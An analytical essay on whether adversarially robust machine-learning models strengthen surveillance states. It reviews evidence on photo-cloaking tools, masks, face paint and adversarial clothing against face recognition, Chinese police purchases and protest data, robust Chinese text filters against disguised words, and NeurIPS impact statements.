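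Real lists often contain 512 numbers, but suppose they had only two. A database stores Anna's photograph as (2, 3) and Ben's as (6, 1). A street camera then photographs Anna, and the network produces (2.5, 3.5). The distance between two lists $a$ and $b$ is

$$d=\sqrt{(a_1-b_1)^2+(a_2-b_2)^2}$$

The new picture is 0.7 from Anna's entry and 4.3 from Ben's, so Anna is the nearest match. The operator sets a threshold, say 1, beyond which the software reports no match. A higher threshold means the software misses fewer people but wrongly matches more strangers.

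A mask or face paint changes the new picture, so the software may fail to find a face, or may produce a list of numbers too far from the stored one to match. Some patterned clothing is meant to work at an earlier step, by fooling programs that look for people in a scene.

Altering photographs before posting them changes the entry stored in the database. Suppose Anna changes every picture she posts so that the network turns it into (7, 6), and a company builds its database from those pictures. The street camera's picture of her, which the network turns into (2.5, 3.5), is now 5.1 from her entry. With a threshold of 1, the software finds no match. If it instead always returns the nearest face, it names Ben.

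### Photographs that have to fool every later model

Fawkes, a free program that academic researchers released in July 2020, makes alterations of this kind, which are meant to be almost invisible to people. Users had downloaded it 500,000 times by April 2021. LowKey, released in January 2021, does a similar job through a website. Both tools compute their alterations to fool recognition models they have access to, and rely on other models failing in the same way.

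Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, argued that no tool for altering photographs can protect people from facial recognition for long. Users have to alter a photograph before posting it and can't change the copy a company takes, but the company can switch to a new model years later. Faces change slowly enough that a model trained on pictures of someone at 20 can still recognise them at 30. The company therefore needs only one model, at any time in those years, that the old alteration doesn't fool. It can then rely on its old photographs and ignore newer ones with better protection.

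The test used more than 50,000 photographs of 530 celebrities. In each run, a tool altered all of one celebrity's pictures in the recogniser's database, and the recogniser then tried to identify that person in unaltered pictures. The results are averages over 20 celebrities. The tools worked against WebFace, an older recogniser, which failed on 8 per cent of pictures of unprotected people and on 55 to 77 per cent of pictures of protected people.

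The first test was of a company that knows nothing about the tools and merely waits for better models.

| Tool | Recognisers it fooled | Recognisers it didn't fool |
|---|---|---|
| Fawkes 0.3 (July 2020) | WebFace, which it was designed to fool | all the others |
| Fawkes 1.0 (April 2021) | WebFace, Celeb1M, VGG-Face, FaceNet, ArcFace | MagFace, adapted CLIP |
| LowKey (January 2021) | all the standard ones, including MagFace | adapted CLIP |

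The Fawkes results support the argument well. MagFace appeared in March 2021, eight months after the first version of Fawkes, and even the Fawkes version released a month after MagFace didn't fool it. The evidence on LowKey is weaker, because it rests on CLIP, a general image model that OpenAI released in the same month as LowKey. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues adapted CLIP to faces themselves, and knew of no real recognition system that used it. But they also altered ordinary photographs to fool the leading image models of 2015, and these alterations had almost no effect on much later models.

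A company that doesn't want to wait can train its model to resist the tools. Both are public, so it can run them on photographs it already has. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues did this for half of the celebrities, then trained WebFace to recognise each person in both the altered and the unaltered pictures. Afterwards, people who used the tools were no harder to recognise than anyone else. This is easier than the adversarial training described earlier, in which the attack adapts to the model at every step, because the alteration in a posted photograph never changes. A tool that altered each user's pictures in a different, secret way might prevent this kind of training, but nobody had built one. It would still fail against a company that waited.

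The company can also keep its accuracy by using its most accurate model first and turning to the robust one only when the first model's confidence is low, which happened with fewer than 2 per cent of unaltered pictures. The combination was at least as accurate on unaltered pictures as MagFace alone, which scored 96.6 per cent.

Switching to a better tool doesn't make up for pictures already online with weaker protection. When all of someone's pictures were protected with Fawkes 1.0, Celeb1M failed every time, but when half had the older protection, it failed only 6 per cent of the time. A single unaltered picture online also greatly weakened the protection, and many people have pictures online from before these tools existed.

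Using one of the tools could attract attention. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues trained a detector that found 99.8 per cent of altered photographs with hardly any false alarms, and they warned that police might target the people who posted them.

The experiments used tidy photographs of celebrities and only one protected person at a time, which may have made recognition easier than in practice. However, they counted only the recogniser's top match, whereas police might look through 50 candidates. Different conditions would change the percentages, but the user would still have to act before the recogniser's operator does.

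### When everyone wore a mask

In 2020 millions of people covered much of their faces for reasons unrelated to surveillance, which gave developers a commercial reason to recognise people with covered faces. The US standards institute NIST, which regularly tests commercial recognisers, measured how well they did this.

In *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A*, Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020) tested 89 face recognisers that developers had submitted before the pandemic. They drew digital masks on photographs of travellers at the US border and had the recognisers compare these with unmasked photographs from the travellers' applications. At a threshold that let through at most one impostor in 100,000, the best recognisers failed to match about 0.3 per cent of unmasked faces and 5 per cent of faces in the largest masks, which hid about 70 per cent of the face. Some others failed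 on less than 1 per cent of unmasked faces but on 20 to 50 per cent of masked ones.

How well a mask hid someone depended heavily on which software the operator had bought. Slides from NIST (2020) compare two pre-pandemic recognisers tested with the same mask. One failed on 0.4 per cent of faces without the mask and 2.4 per cent with it. The other's failure rate rose from 1 to 43 per cent.

The follow-up, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020), came out in November and added 65 recognisers submitted since mid-March. Their median failure rate on masked faces was about 25 per cent lower than the older ones', and some developers had cut their failure rate to as little as a tenth of its earlier level. The best recognisers now failed on 2.4 to 5 per cent of masked faces, about as often as the best of mid-2017 had failed on bare faces. The table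 shows how many times more often the median recogniser failed when people wore masks.

| Position of the mask | Submitted before the pandemic | Submitted since mid-March 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Below the nose | 10 times | 6 times |
| Over the nose, as usual | 25 times | 20 times |
| Almost up to the eyes | 36 times | 30 times |

NIST didn't know which developers had designed their software with masks in mind, and recognisers were improving anyway. But a tenfold drop in errors within months is hard to explain unless some developers had designed for masks. Other recognisers did well on bare faces but still failed on 10 to 40 per cent of masked ones.

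Both reports concern people who face the camera and want the software to recognise them, as at passport control. The software checked each face against one stored photograph, which is easier than searching for a stranger in a crowd. The masks were also drawings rather than real masks.

Biometric Update's *Facial recognition up to 96 percent accurate with masks* reports that the US Department of Homeland Security tested facial recognition on 582 volunteers from 60 countries, with and without their own masks, in a setting like an airport. The Federal Laboratory Consortium's *DHS finds facial recognition tech in COVID-19 mask wearers up to 96%* reports that the median system identified about 93 per cent of people without masks and 77 per cent with them, while the best identified nearly 100 and 96 per cent.

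Masks hid some people better than others. Biometric Update's *DHS finds masks cause jump in face biometrics errors for some races* reported that even the top systems fell short of a 95 per cent success rate for Black volunteers in masks. These failures might help someone trying to avoid recognition, but at an airport they mean more delays for Black travellers.

Accuracy had improved by the Department of Homeland Security's 2021 test, although masks still caused errors in some systems. Biometric Update's *DHS Biometric Rally 2021 results show accuracy gains* reports that three-quarters of the errors occurred while the system was taking the photograph. Better cameras might therefore do more than better matching software to help systems identify people wearing masks.

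### Paint, hats and patterned clothes

In 2020, the reputation of disguises designed to fool recognition software rested on very little testing. *Ethical Testing in the Real World* (Albert, Delano et al., 2020) examined seven papers on adversarial hats, glasses and clothing, with particular attention to those the press had covered widely. Six of the papers reported tests on a total of 25 people, often the researchers themselves or their friends and colleagues, and the seventh didn't state how many people had tried its disguise. An "invisibility cloak" and an "invisible mask" were each worn by only one person. The seven papers aren't a fair sample of the field, but they are the ones the public was most likely to hear about.

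Later tests were larger, and the disguises worked less well. Petrelli and colleagues asked product designers how they would avoid recognition, then made seven disguises from their ideas. Thirty-nine people wore each in turn and walked towards a camera positioned as it would be at an entry gate. The researchers analysed the videos in 2023 and ran them through newer recognisers in January 2024. The table shows the percentage of people identified in 2023 and then in 2024, for no disguise and for five of the disguises. The ethnic groups are those used in the study.

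| Disguise | White (22 people) | Brown (9 people) | Black (8 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 → 100 | 89 → 100 | 88 → 100 |
| Face covering with lines | 18 → 76 | 33 → 100 | 25 → 62 |
| Face covering with blobs | 33 → 90 | 33 → 89 | 25 → 50 |
| Face covering with crosses | 48 → 95 | 56 → 100 | 50 → 100 |
| Goggles | 40 → 68 | 44 → 89 | 43 → 38 |
| Hat that lights up the face | 55 → 45 | 78 → 100 | 75 → 88 |

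Most of the protection disappeared in about a year. The two falls in the table are small, equivalent to about two white participants for the hat and at most one Black participant for the goggles. Most of the best results in 2024 came from QMagFace, whose developers built it to cope with bad lighting and awkward head positions. This corruption robustness also defeated disguises that the developers had probably never seen, so a recogniser can become harder to escape without anyone training it against people who want to hide.

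In some respects, the study makes recognition look easier than it is. The software had only 39 people to choose from, and each figure comes from the settings that worked best on that disguise, whereas a real operator has to choose settings in advance. But the researchers used free software to keep the videos private, and they expected commercial systems to do better. In an earlier trial with 14 people, recognition was much worse in a corridor with uneven lighting and in a hall with a high camera.

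A disguise can also cast suspicion on someone else. In the 2023 tests, the software mistook white participants for one bearded Indian man 55 times when they wore no disguise, and an average of about 95 times in each of the ten disguised conditions.

Face paint did even less in a March 2026 study. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) used a computer to generate patterns designed to confuse ten recognisers. The best pattern reduced their average accuracy to 26 per cent in simulated pictures. When the researchers painted it on 20 people, average accuracy was 80 per cent, compared with 99.5 per cent for bare faces and 95 per cent for a random pattern. Five recognisers still scored above 90 per cent, while two older ones fell to about 50 per cent.

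To stay hidden while walking through a city, a person has to escape every camera. If a recogniser correctly identifies the person in 80 per cent of photographs and its mistakes are independent, the chance of escaping three photographs is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent. The mistakes wouldn't be independent, because the same paint is on the same face each time. The chance is therefore probably higher, but it still falls with every extra photograph.

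The paint might do better outside the laboratory, where photographs are often less sharp and less well lit than those in the test. Several participants found that their phones wouldn't unlock while they wore the paint. A search through millions of faces also needs a strict threshold for a match, which would make a changed face easier to miss. Borsukiewicz and colleagues, whose research the Luxembourg Army funded, present the paint as a way to make mass surveillance more expensive, and accept that covering the face would usually hide a person better.

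Companies now sell adversarial clothing to the public. In August 2026 the security expert Bruce Schneier called it "mostly security theater" in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (Schneier, 2026). He saw no reason to trust the clothes without serious testing, and noted that even a garment that passed a test might stop working after a software update. He also quoted an observer who valued such clothes as a visible sign of resistance, even if they didn't work perfectly. That is a sensible reason to wear them, as long as the wearer doesn't expect anonymity.

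### Do disguises lead to worse surveillance?

Schneier was also one of the four authors of *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, which describes how disguises could make surveillance more invasive. Albert and colleagues imagine a state using face recognition to suppress a peaceful protest:

1. The protesters wear masks.
2. The state adopts software that recognises partly covered faces, so the protesters switch to adversarial clothing.
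3. The state hardens its software against the clothing with a publicly available toolkit, so the protesters wear 3D-printed glasses.
4. The state gives up on faces and identifies people by their irises or the way they walk.

People who never wore a disguise also end up subject to the new surveillance, which may be harder to avoid than a camera that needs to see a face.

The pandemic partly supports the second step, since software got better at recognising masked faces within months of masks becoming common. But its developers were responding to customers whose travellers and staff wore masks, and there is no sign that protesters prompted the change. The third step may be unnecessary, because in the experiments with Fawkes and with Petrelli's disguises, newer recognisers overcame most of the protection even though nobody had designed them to do so.

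As for the fourth step, a state has reasons to identify people by their walk even if nobody wears a disguise. Petrelli and colleagues suggest this method for places where cameras get a poor view of faces, because it works with low-resolution video. A government that wanted to follow people through a badly lit station would have the same reason to buy it. Disguises could speed up the purchase, but the scenario includes no evidence that they would cause it.

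The scenario also assumes that the disguises work well enough to force the state to respond. If the disguises fail, the state has little reason to escalate, but the people wearing them are in danger. Several researchers behind *Ethical Testing in the Real World* said advocates had approached them about using such techniques in high-risk situations. VentureBeat reported that a failure in such a situation could lead to imprisonment.

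A disguise that works a little can increase the number of people identified if it persuades some to take risks they would otherwise avoid. Suppose a system recognises 99.5 per cent of bare faces and 80.2 per cent of painted ones, as in the face-paint study. If 1,000 people wear the paint to a protest they would have attended anyway, the system recognises 802 of them instead of 995. But if 200 of them went only because they trusted the paint, then without it 800 people would have gone and the system would have recognised 796, six fewer than with the paint. Both percentages would be lower in a real crowd, which is harder to photograph, but the paint would still increase the number of people identified if enough of them went because they trusted it.

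Altered photographs are a less reliable way to hide. They gave no protection against a recogniser trained on the output of the tool that altered them, so anyone who posted pictures only because they trusted the tool lost privacy.

People who wear a disguise have one advantage over those who alter photographs. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues point out that the operator has to choose a recogniser before the person walks past, so the wearer can adapt to it. This advantage is lost if the operator keeps the video, because the disguise then has to fool every later recogniser as well. The retest by Petrelli and colleagues shows how quickly a disguise can stop working. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues concluded that people need laws restricting face recognition more than they need better tools. A law that made operators delete their recordings would also help people in disguise, because later recognisers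 would have no video to search.

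## Do robust models strengthen authoritarian states?

A law that makes operators delete their recordings does little to restrain a government that no court can overrule. Geisler and colleagues had such governments in mind in 2020 when they warned that robust models might leave "fewer loopholes" in surveillance. Robustness strengthens a state in this way only if the state uses the model, people are escaping it through some weakness, robustness removes that weakness, and the state gains control as a result, for instance because it catches more protesters or because fewer people dare to protest.

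A simple formula shows when the two middle steps matter. Suppose software examines a share $c$ of the people or messages the state is looking for. A share $u$ of those try to fool it, and a share $s$ of their attempts work. If the software makes no other mistakes, the share it catches is

$$c\,(1-u\,s)$$

The table uses invented figures to compare a weak model with a robust one. Half of all attempts to fool the weak model succeed, compared with a tenth for the robust model.

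| System | Examined | Try to fool it | Caught by weak model | Caught by robust model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras, few of them linked to software | 7% | 10% | 6.7% | 6.9% |
| Cameras, all linked to software | 100% | 10% | 95% | 99% |
| Text filter that most writers try to evade | 100% | 80% | 60% | 92% |

Robustness adds almost nothing in the first row because most of the cameras have no software to fool. It adds the most to the text filter, which scans everything and which many people try to evade.

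### Police purchases and protests in China

The best evidence that AI surveillance helps rulers comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with records of almost three million government contracts, which it matches to a list of 7,837 companies that make face recognition. In one contract, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

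When a prefecture, usually a city and its surroundings, had one standard deviation more unrest, its police bought about 0.2 standard deviations more face recognition in the next quarter. They also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, police forces hired fewer people and gave a larger share of new recruits desk jobs. Local officials evidently believed the technology was useful, but they could have been wrong.

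It is harder to test whether face recognition prevents unrest, because police buy more of it where they expect trouble. Those places might have more protests than others even if the software prevented some. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which the police can't control. When people were protesting elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder and rain helped to predict whether a given prefecture would have unrest too. They then checked if weather that favoured protest led to less unrest in prefectures where the police already had more face recognition.

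It did. In their basic estimate, the effect of such weather on unrest was

$$0.92-0.23A$$

where $A$ is how much face recognition the police had bought by the previous quarter, in standard deviations above the average. With an average amount, weather that was one standard deviation more favourable to protest raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. With one standard deviation more face recognition, it raised unrest by only 0.69, which is a quarter less. Where police had bought both face recognition and cameras, the same increase in the combined stock cut the effect by more than half. Cameras alone had no clear effect, and neither did AI bought by public bodies other than the police, such as hospitals and schools. This suggests that the police's use of the software made the difference, rather than some general enthusiasm for technology.

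The size of the effect is very uncertain. The basic estimate is compatible with anything from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. Unrest is also concentrated, averaging 2.4 events per prefecture per quarter with a standard deviation of 18.5, so a few turbulent places may strongly influence the result. In average weather, larger combined stocks of software and cameras were associated with more unrest. By these estimates, the combination reduced unrest only when the weather was at least 0.43 standard deviations more favourable to protest than average. This pattern would appear if police bought equipment where unrest was growing, but it still makes the evidence less clear than the headline result.

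Although the weather was random, purchases of face recognition were not. Prefectures that bought more may also have recruited more informers or paid more protesters to go home. Beraja and colleagues checked past unrest, police hiring and local leaders' chances of promotion, and none of these explained the result. Censorship could also have hidden unrest from the news reports, but they found similar results for protests, demands and threats, which differ in how sensitive they are. They cautioned against crediting China's political stability mainly to AI.

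*AI-tocracy* is good evidence for the first step of the argument and reasonable evidence that surveillance software can reduce unrest, but it doesn't test the steps in between. Beraja and colleagues counted contracts without distinguishing software that any mask could defeat from software that recognised masked faces. Their results could therefore come entirely from people who never tried to hide from the software.

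### Selling the systems abroad

Chinese companies also export surveillance software. Beraja and colleagues identified 176 export deals and found that a company became about three times as likely to start exporting after winning a police contract in a place with recent unrest. Two years after such a contract, the company had also produced about 49 per cent more software, including products for ordinary businesses.

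In a later paper, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), the same four economists found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import surveillance AI from China, particularly in years of domestic unrest. These imports coincided with a decline in the quality of the buyers' political institutions. The imports may have contributed to the decline, but governments that already planned to weaken their courts and parliaments may have been the most eager to buy.

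Exports spread robustness because a government that buys finished software gets whatever robustness the developers built into it. A state with no machine-learning researchers of its own could buy facial recognition software that works on masked faces because developers had built it for airports and employers elsewhere.

### How Chinese writers get past a filter

Text filtering is a closer test of the middle steps, because writers often try to fool filters and companies have built models to stop them. Many Chinese characters sound or look alike, so writers can disguise a word by swapping one character for another. They can also spell the word in pinyin, the standard system for writing Chinese sounds in Latin letters.

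The best-known political example of evading a text filter is "river crab". Chinese internet users called censorship "harmonisation", or *hexie*, after official talk of a harmonious society. According to *AI in an iron grip*, a 2026 article by the Russian investigative outlet The Insider, filters blocked the word, so people wrote "river crab", which sounds almost the same in Chinese. A list of banned words missed the substitute, and only a human moderator could tell what the writer meant.

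*TextShield* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2020) sorts the disguises that people use on Chinese social media into six types, which covered more than 98 per cent of the examples it examined. The table shows four of these types.

| Disguise | Original | Altered version |
|---|---|---|
| Similar shape | 赌博 (gambling) | 堵博, where the first character now means "block" |
| Same sound | 色情 (pornography) | 涩情, also pronounced *se qing* |
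| Latin spelling | 智障 (idiot) | zhi zhang |
| Split characters | 炸弹 (bomb) | 火乍弓单, the parts of each character written separately |

The other two are inserting a meaningless character and switching a character to its traditional form. Users relied mostly on insertions and Latin spelling, which take little effort.

### What TextShield and RoCBert can resist

Li and colleagues at Zhejiang University, the e-commerce company Alibaba and other institutions built TextShield to recognize text disguised in these ways. It first translates a disguised sentence back into normal Chinese, using a model trained on two million pairs of altered and original sentences. It then describes each character by the characters that usually appear near it, a small picture of its shape, and its pronunciation. A classifier uses all three descriptions, so it may still recognize a character by its sound when the character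 looks wrong.

The next table compares an ordinary filter with the same type of filter protected by TextShield. The disguised posts are real posts the researchers collected from social media, each with up to three disguises.

| Test | Abuse, ordinary | Abuse, TextShield | Pornography, ordinary | Pornography, TextShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test posts classified correctly | 88% | 88% | 90% | 89% |
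| Disguised posts caught | 48.0% | 92.0% | 42.6% | 92.6% |
| Automated attacks that succeeded | 86.0% | 21.9% | 83.9% | 23.6% |

In the last row, a program tailored its attacks to each filter by repeatedly changing words and checking the filter's response. TextShield therefore held up fairly well even when the attacker could adapt to it. It also lost hardly any accuracy on standard posts, unlike the robust image models described earlier.

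Same-sound characters were the hardest to undo. The translation step corrected fewer than a fifth of them in abusive posts, compared with more than 60 per cent of insertions. The classifier could often catch the post anyway, because it needed only one or two recognisable words. But all the disguised posts in the test were posts a filter should block, so the result doesn't show how many harmless posts with typing errors, puns or unusual spellings the same filter would remove.

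Commercial filters did much worse in 2020, when the attack program fooled services from Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and NetEase in 81 to 94 per cent of attempts. The companies had claimed that their services could handle look-alike and sound-alike characters.

Two years later, Su, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *RoCBert*, tried a different method at WeChat AI, part of the Chinese company Tencent. They made a general language model resistant to disguised text before anyone trained it for a particular task. They disguised about 15 per cent of the characters in each training sentence, as many as they could without making it hard for people to read, and trained the model to represent the disguised and original sentences similarly. On a test of whether a text was positive or negative, RoCBert was right 91 per cent of the time without disguises and 68 to 83 per cent under three kinds of attack. A standard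 model did equally well without disguises but scored only 47 to 62 per cent under attack.

RoCBert's advantage almost disappeared on messages that real users had disguised. On a test set of about 400 disguised and harmless messages, it classified 87.1 per cent correctly, compared with 85.9 per cent for the next best model of the same size, a difference of roughly five messages. Su and colleagues attribute the small gap to the fact that all the models had trained on real disguised messages for this task. A company that collects enough disguised messages from its users may therefore get most of the benefit from ordinary retraining.

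Writers can still find new ways to fool text classifiers. In *Multimodal adversarial example generation method for Chinese text classification*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) fooled two strong types of Chinese language model in 33 to 66 per cent of attempts.

### From pornography to politics

Li and colleagues wanted to protect people, especially the young, from abusive, pornographic and violent posts. Su and colleagues wanted to stop junk adverts, pornography and abuse. Neither team said it was building a tool for political censorship, and neither tested political text. Li and colleagues reported that they were adding TextShield to GreenNet, Alibaba's commercial filter, but that alone isn't evidence that anyone used it against political speech.

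The methods would be easy to adapt, though. The filter learns to apply whatever labels people give its training posts, even when new posts are disguised. With enough examples of banned political posts, the same three descriptions of each character would help a filter recognise a disguised reference to the Tiananmen Square massacre. Chinese companies also have a strong reason to try, because the law holds them responsible for what their users post, as The Insider notes. A company that already runs a robust pornography filter would have to spend little more to make its political filter robust too.

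A robust filter is less useful against new allusions than against altered words. "River crab" is an altered version of a known word, so a model that compares sounds can connect the two. But if people start calling a politician by a cartoon character's name, there is no original spelling to restore, and the filter will miss the allusion until it learns the new meaning from examples.

Accounts differ on how well AI now handles such cases. The Insider reports, without giving a source, that Chinese systems can read context, recognise sarcasm and decipher upside-down text in blurred images, so companies need people only to train the systems and settle the most complex political cases. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank partly funded by Australia's defence department, concluded in *The Party's AI* (2025) that AI does much of the censorship in China but that human reviewers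 are still needed for cultural and political judgement. Both accounts suggest that better models save labour, which leaves censors more time for posts that are harder to detect.

Text filtering supports the middle steps of the argument better than any other example, because people evade filters by disguising words and robust models catch most of those disguises. But evidence that these particular models tightened political control is missing.

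### China, Russia and Iran in 2026

Cameras are a weaker case, partly because states differ so much in which systems they can get working. The Insider reports more than 600 million surveillance cameras in China. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, a 2025 preprint from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative (Barez, Friend and colleagues), gives a figure of over 200 million for a single national programme, Sharp Eyes, based on a 2019 report. The two figures are probably counts of different things, and neither shows how many cameras can recognise a face.

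China also has surveillance methods that work when people cover their faces. According to The Insider, the company Watrix can identify people by how they walk, from behind and at up to 50 metres, with more than 90 per cent accuracy. The article doesn't give the number of people the system had to choose from, which greatly affects how impressive that figure is. Other cameras reportedly detect someone unfolding a banner, which a mask can't prevent, and alert a censor before anyone has read it.

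Russia is much closer to the first row of the table at the start of this section. The Insider reports that only about 7 per cent of the country's 15 million cameras were connected to AI in May 2026. The government plans a single national platform at a cost of about 2 billion roubles ($24 million). In the meantime, people can walk past an unconnected camera without being automatically recognised, even if they wear nothing unusual, though police could still identify them later by running saved footage through software. The head of Russia's Investigative Committee said in July that new software had helped his staff search terabytes of video and identify hundreds of suspects.

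Russia's security service, the FSB, had less success with a system meant to read the news, identify activists and predict protests. Its contractor, a company in Kazan, couldn't make the service stable or connect its public and secret parts, and never finished it. Robustness to attack wouldn't have helped, because the project never produced a working model.

Iran has imported some of its surveillance technology. FindFace, a face recognition program from the Russian company NtechLab, has appeared there, and Russia has shared technology with the mobile operator Ariantel to help Iran copy SORM, Russia's system for recording calls, messages and browsing. As with the exports from China, the reports identify the suppliers but contain little information about how often people fool the systems.

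Barez and colleagues describe similar systems in several countries, but they take no position on whether machine learning is a central cause of the recent rise in authoritarian politics. This is sensible, because examples of governments using AI can't show what those governments would have done without it.

### Other ways to control people

Authoritarian states controlled people long before they had face recognition. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had roughly 180,000 informers, or around one for every 90 people. An informer at a meeting knows who was there, whatever they were wearing, and can report what they said.

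Linked records can also make a disguise useless. In Xinjiang, the Chinese authorities use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data from cameras, Wi-Fi and police checkpoints to flag people it classes as risky. Russia compares the location of people's phones with footage from city cameras. Suppose a masked woman walks through an empty square with her phone in her pocket. The face recognition system may fail to identify her, but the phone network has already recorded her location. The police can then identify her without a robust vision model, and a weak model would protect her only if she left her phone at home.

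Speed may also matter more than robustness. In *Influence-Based Mini-Batching for Graph Neural Networks*, Gasteiger, Qian and Günnemann (2022) ran graph networks up to 130 times faster than earlier methods of similar accuracy. They warned that fast analysis of whole populations could help totalitarian regimes detect resistance networks as they form. Günnemann also worked on the Soft Medoid, whose inventors worried about loopholes, but the danger in this later warning comes from analysing everyone's connections quickly, even if nobody tries to hide them.

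Finally, people may obey because they think the system works. The Insider describes Chinese citizens who feel that an algorithm follows their every step and message, and who adjust their behaviour. Someone who believes that a camera will identify her 90 per cent of the time may stay away from a protest even if the true figure is 20 per cent. The government benefits from the camera's reputation, so making the camera more robust adds little deterrence until enough people test it and find that it fails.

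Robustness may matter even if these explanations are correct, and the factors they describe can reinforce its effect. Reliable recognition makes linked records more useful, because each sighting goes into the right person's file. Well-publicised arrests of people in disguise would also make the fear more reasonable. The effect of robustness is likely to be largest where software already examines nearly everything and the state has no other way to catch people, and smallest where informers or phones would expose them anyway.

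### Would fewer mistakes protect innocent people?

A more reliable system might at least harm fewer people by mistake. Suppose police scan a million faces for a handful of suspects. Software that wrongly matches one innocent person in 1,000 would flag about 1,000 of them, while software that wrongly matches one in 10,000 would flag about 100. Where a match leads to arrest, the better software would mean about 900 fewer innocent people arrested.

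Robust training won't necessarily bring this benefit, because it tends to cause more mistakes on unaltered pictures, and most innocent people aren't disguised. An operator can avoid those mistakes by using the robust model only when an ordinary one is unsure, as Radiya-Dixit and colleagues did. But a police force that wanted to catch people in disguise might accept some extra false matches. If the error rate did fall, the police might scan many more people, which could cancel the gain, as with the medical scans described earlier.

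Greater accuracy protects only the people a state considers innocent. If a state treats peaceful protest as a crime, cameras that identify people more accurately make it less likely to arrest bystanders by mistake but more likely to arrest peaceful protesters, who most need to hide from it.

A surveillance system that works badly can still harm people. Officials may act on its output whether or not it is right, and an authoritarian state gives people few ways to challenge a wrong result. If the platform in Xinjiang flags someone for an innocent change in routine, the police can still question or detain them. Unpredictable mistakes may even spread more fear than accurate surveillance, because nobody can be sure which behaviour is safe. Leaving a system easy to fool helps people who know how to fool it, but not those it flags by mistake.

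### Police and immigration officers in democracies

Democracies use many of the same tools. Barez and colleagues report that London's Metropolitan Police used live face recognition at protests, and that courts reviewed its use only months later. They also describe American federal agencies that used face recognition without proper authorisation, and partnerships between Amazon's doorbell camera company, Ring, and more than 1,300 American police forces. Elected governments and independent courts can restrict such systems, but they often learn of them late, and exceptions for national security weaken their control.

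The first publicly known wrongful arrest caused by face recognition in the United States shows how an error can survive human checks. In January 2020, police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams for theft after software matched a poor-quality image from a shop's camera to his old driving-licence photograph, and a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video picked him out of a set of photographs. He spent about 30 hours in custody. The arrest might have been avoided if the software had coped better with poor images, or if officers had asked where he was on the day of the theft. Williams could at least sue, and in 2024 the city agreed to restrict how its police use the technology.

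In 2025, agents of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement began using a phone app called Mobile Fortify to scan people's faces in the street. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, told the news site 404 Media that officials regarded a match as a "definitive" finding about someone's immigration status, and that an agent could disregard even a birth certificate that contradicted the app.

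An agent can hold a phone up to a person's bare face, so few people in this position could exploit a weakness that a robust model would fix. They need the app to identify them correctly, or the agent to look at their birth certificate. If the app earns a reputation for reliability, agents may become less willing to look at the certificate, and a citizen whom the app misidentifies will find it harder to persuade them of the mistake.

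## Should researchers and vendors make every system robust?

Robustness helps whoever operates a system, whether a bank or a secret police force. Researchers who publish general methods rarely know who will use them, but vendors usually know who their customers are.

### What researchers said in 2020

The impact statements that NeurIPS required in 2020 are a useful record of what robustness researchers thought about this question. For their survey *Adversarial for Good?*, Albert and colleagues searched the titles of 1,918 accepted papers for word fragments such as "robust", "adversar" and "poison". They found 154 papers and kept the 91 that dealt with deliberate attacks on models. Those 91 included the Soft Medoid paper and the paper on the primate eye by Reddy and colleagues.

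The four researchers began with 16 papers that the conference had singled out for distinction. They noted recurring assumptions in the statements and used two of these as categories for sorting all the statements. All four read each of the 16 papers, and two read each of the rest. They settled disagreements by discussion. Three of the 91 papers had no statement, so the counts add up to 88.

| Does the statement... | Yes | No | Couldn't tell |
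|---|---|---|---|
| treat robustness as good in itself? | 62 | 11 | 15 |
| treat attackers as bad and defenders as good? | 38 | 8 | 42 |
| name a social harm other than a security risk? | 13 | 75 | – |
| mainly restate the paper's conclusions? | 58 | 30 | – |

About 70 per cent of the statements treated robustness as good in itself, and only 15 per cent named a social harm beyond security. Security was another common worry, raised in 23 statements, and the concern was usually that someone would misuse a published attack.

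*Diversity can be Transferred* (2020), by Tashiro and colleagues, for example, introduced a stronger attack on image classifiers. Their statement lists facial recognition alongside autonomous driving as a safety-critical system that "malicious attackers" could deceive. They defended publishing the attack by arguing that strong attacks lead to better defences, but they didn't mention people who might have a good reason to deceive facial recognition.

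Albert and colleagues concluded that the field's values make it hard for researchers even to think of building tools for people who want to resist a system. The survey's counts are not strong enough evidence for that conclusion. Statements in the "good in itself" category often described robustness as a precondition for safety-critical uses, and their writers may value robustness only as a means to safety. The survey also doesn't report how often its readers agreed about a statement before discussing it.

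Two larger studies suggest that many of the statements took little thought. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected all 1,898 from that year, which averaged 169 words. About one paper in ten effectively opted out, for example by writing "not applicable". In a small survey cited in the paper, most authors had spent less than two hours on their statement, and almost half less than one. Words for "positive" were more common than words for "negative", although Ashurst and colleagues call this a crude measure.

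For *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021), Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos read 300 randomly chosen statements. Sixty-four discussed robustness or reliability, mostly as a technical merit that the method had or lacked. The conference announced the requirement to write them when many projects were nearly finished, so most authors probably wrote their statements too late to change their research. The rules were also confusing. One page said the conference could not reject a paper solely because of its statement, while another said it might reject papers on ethical grounds. Authors therefore had some reason not to mention harms.

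So the 75 statements that named no wider social harm are better evidence of what researchers thought of when a conference asked them for a paragraph than of indifference to surveillance. NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist in 2021, which makes the survey hard to repeat.

### Is robustness good whatever the system is for?

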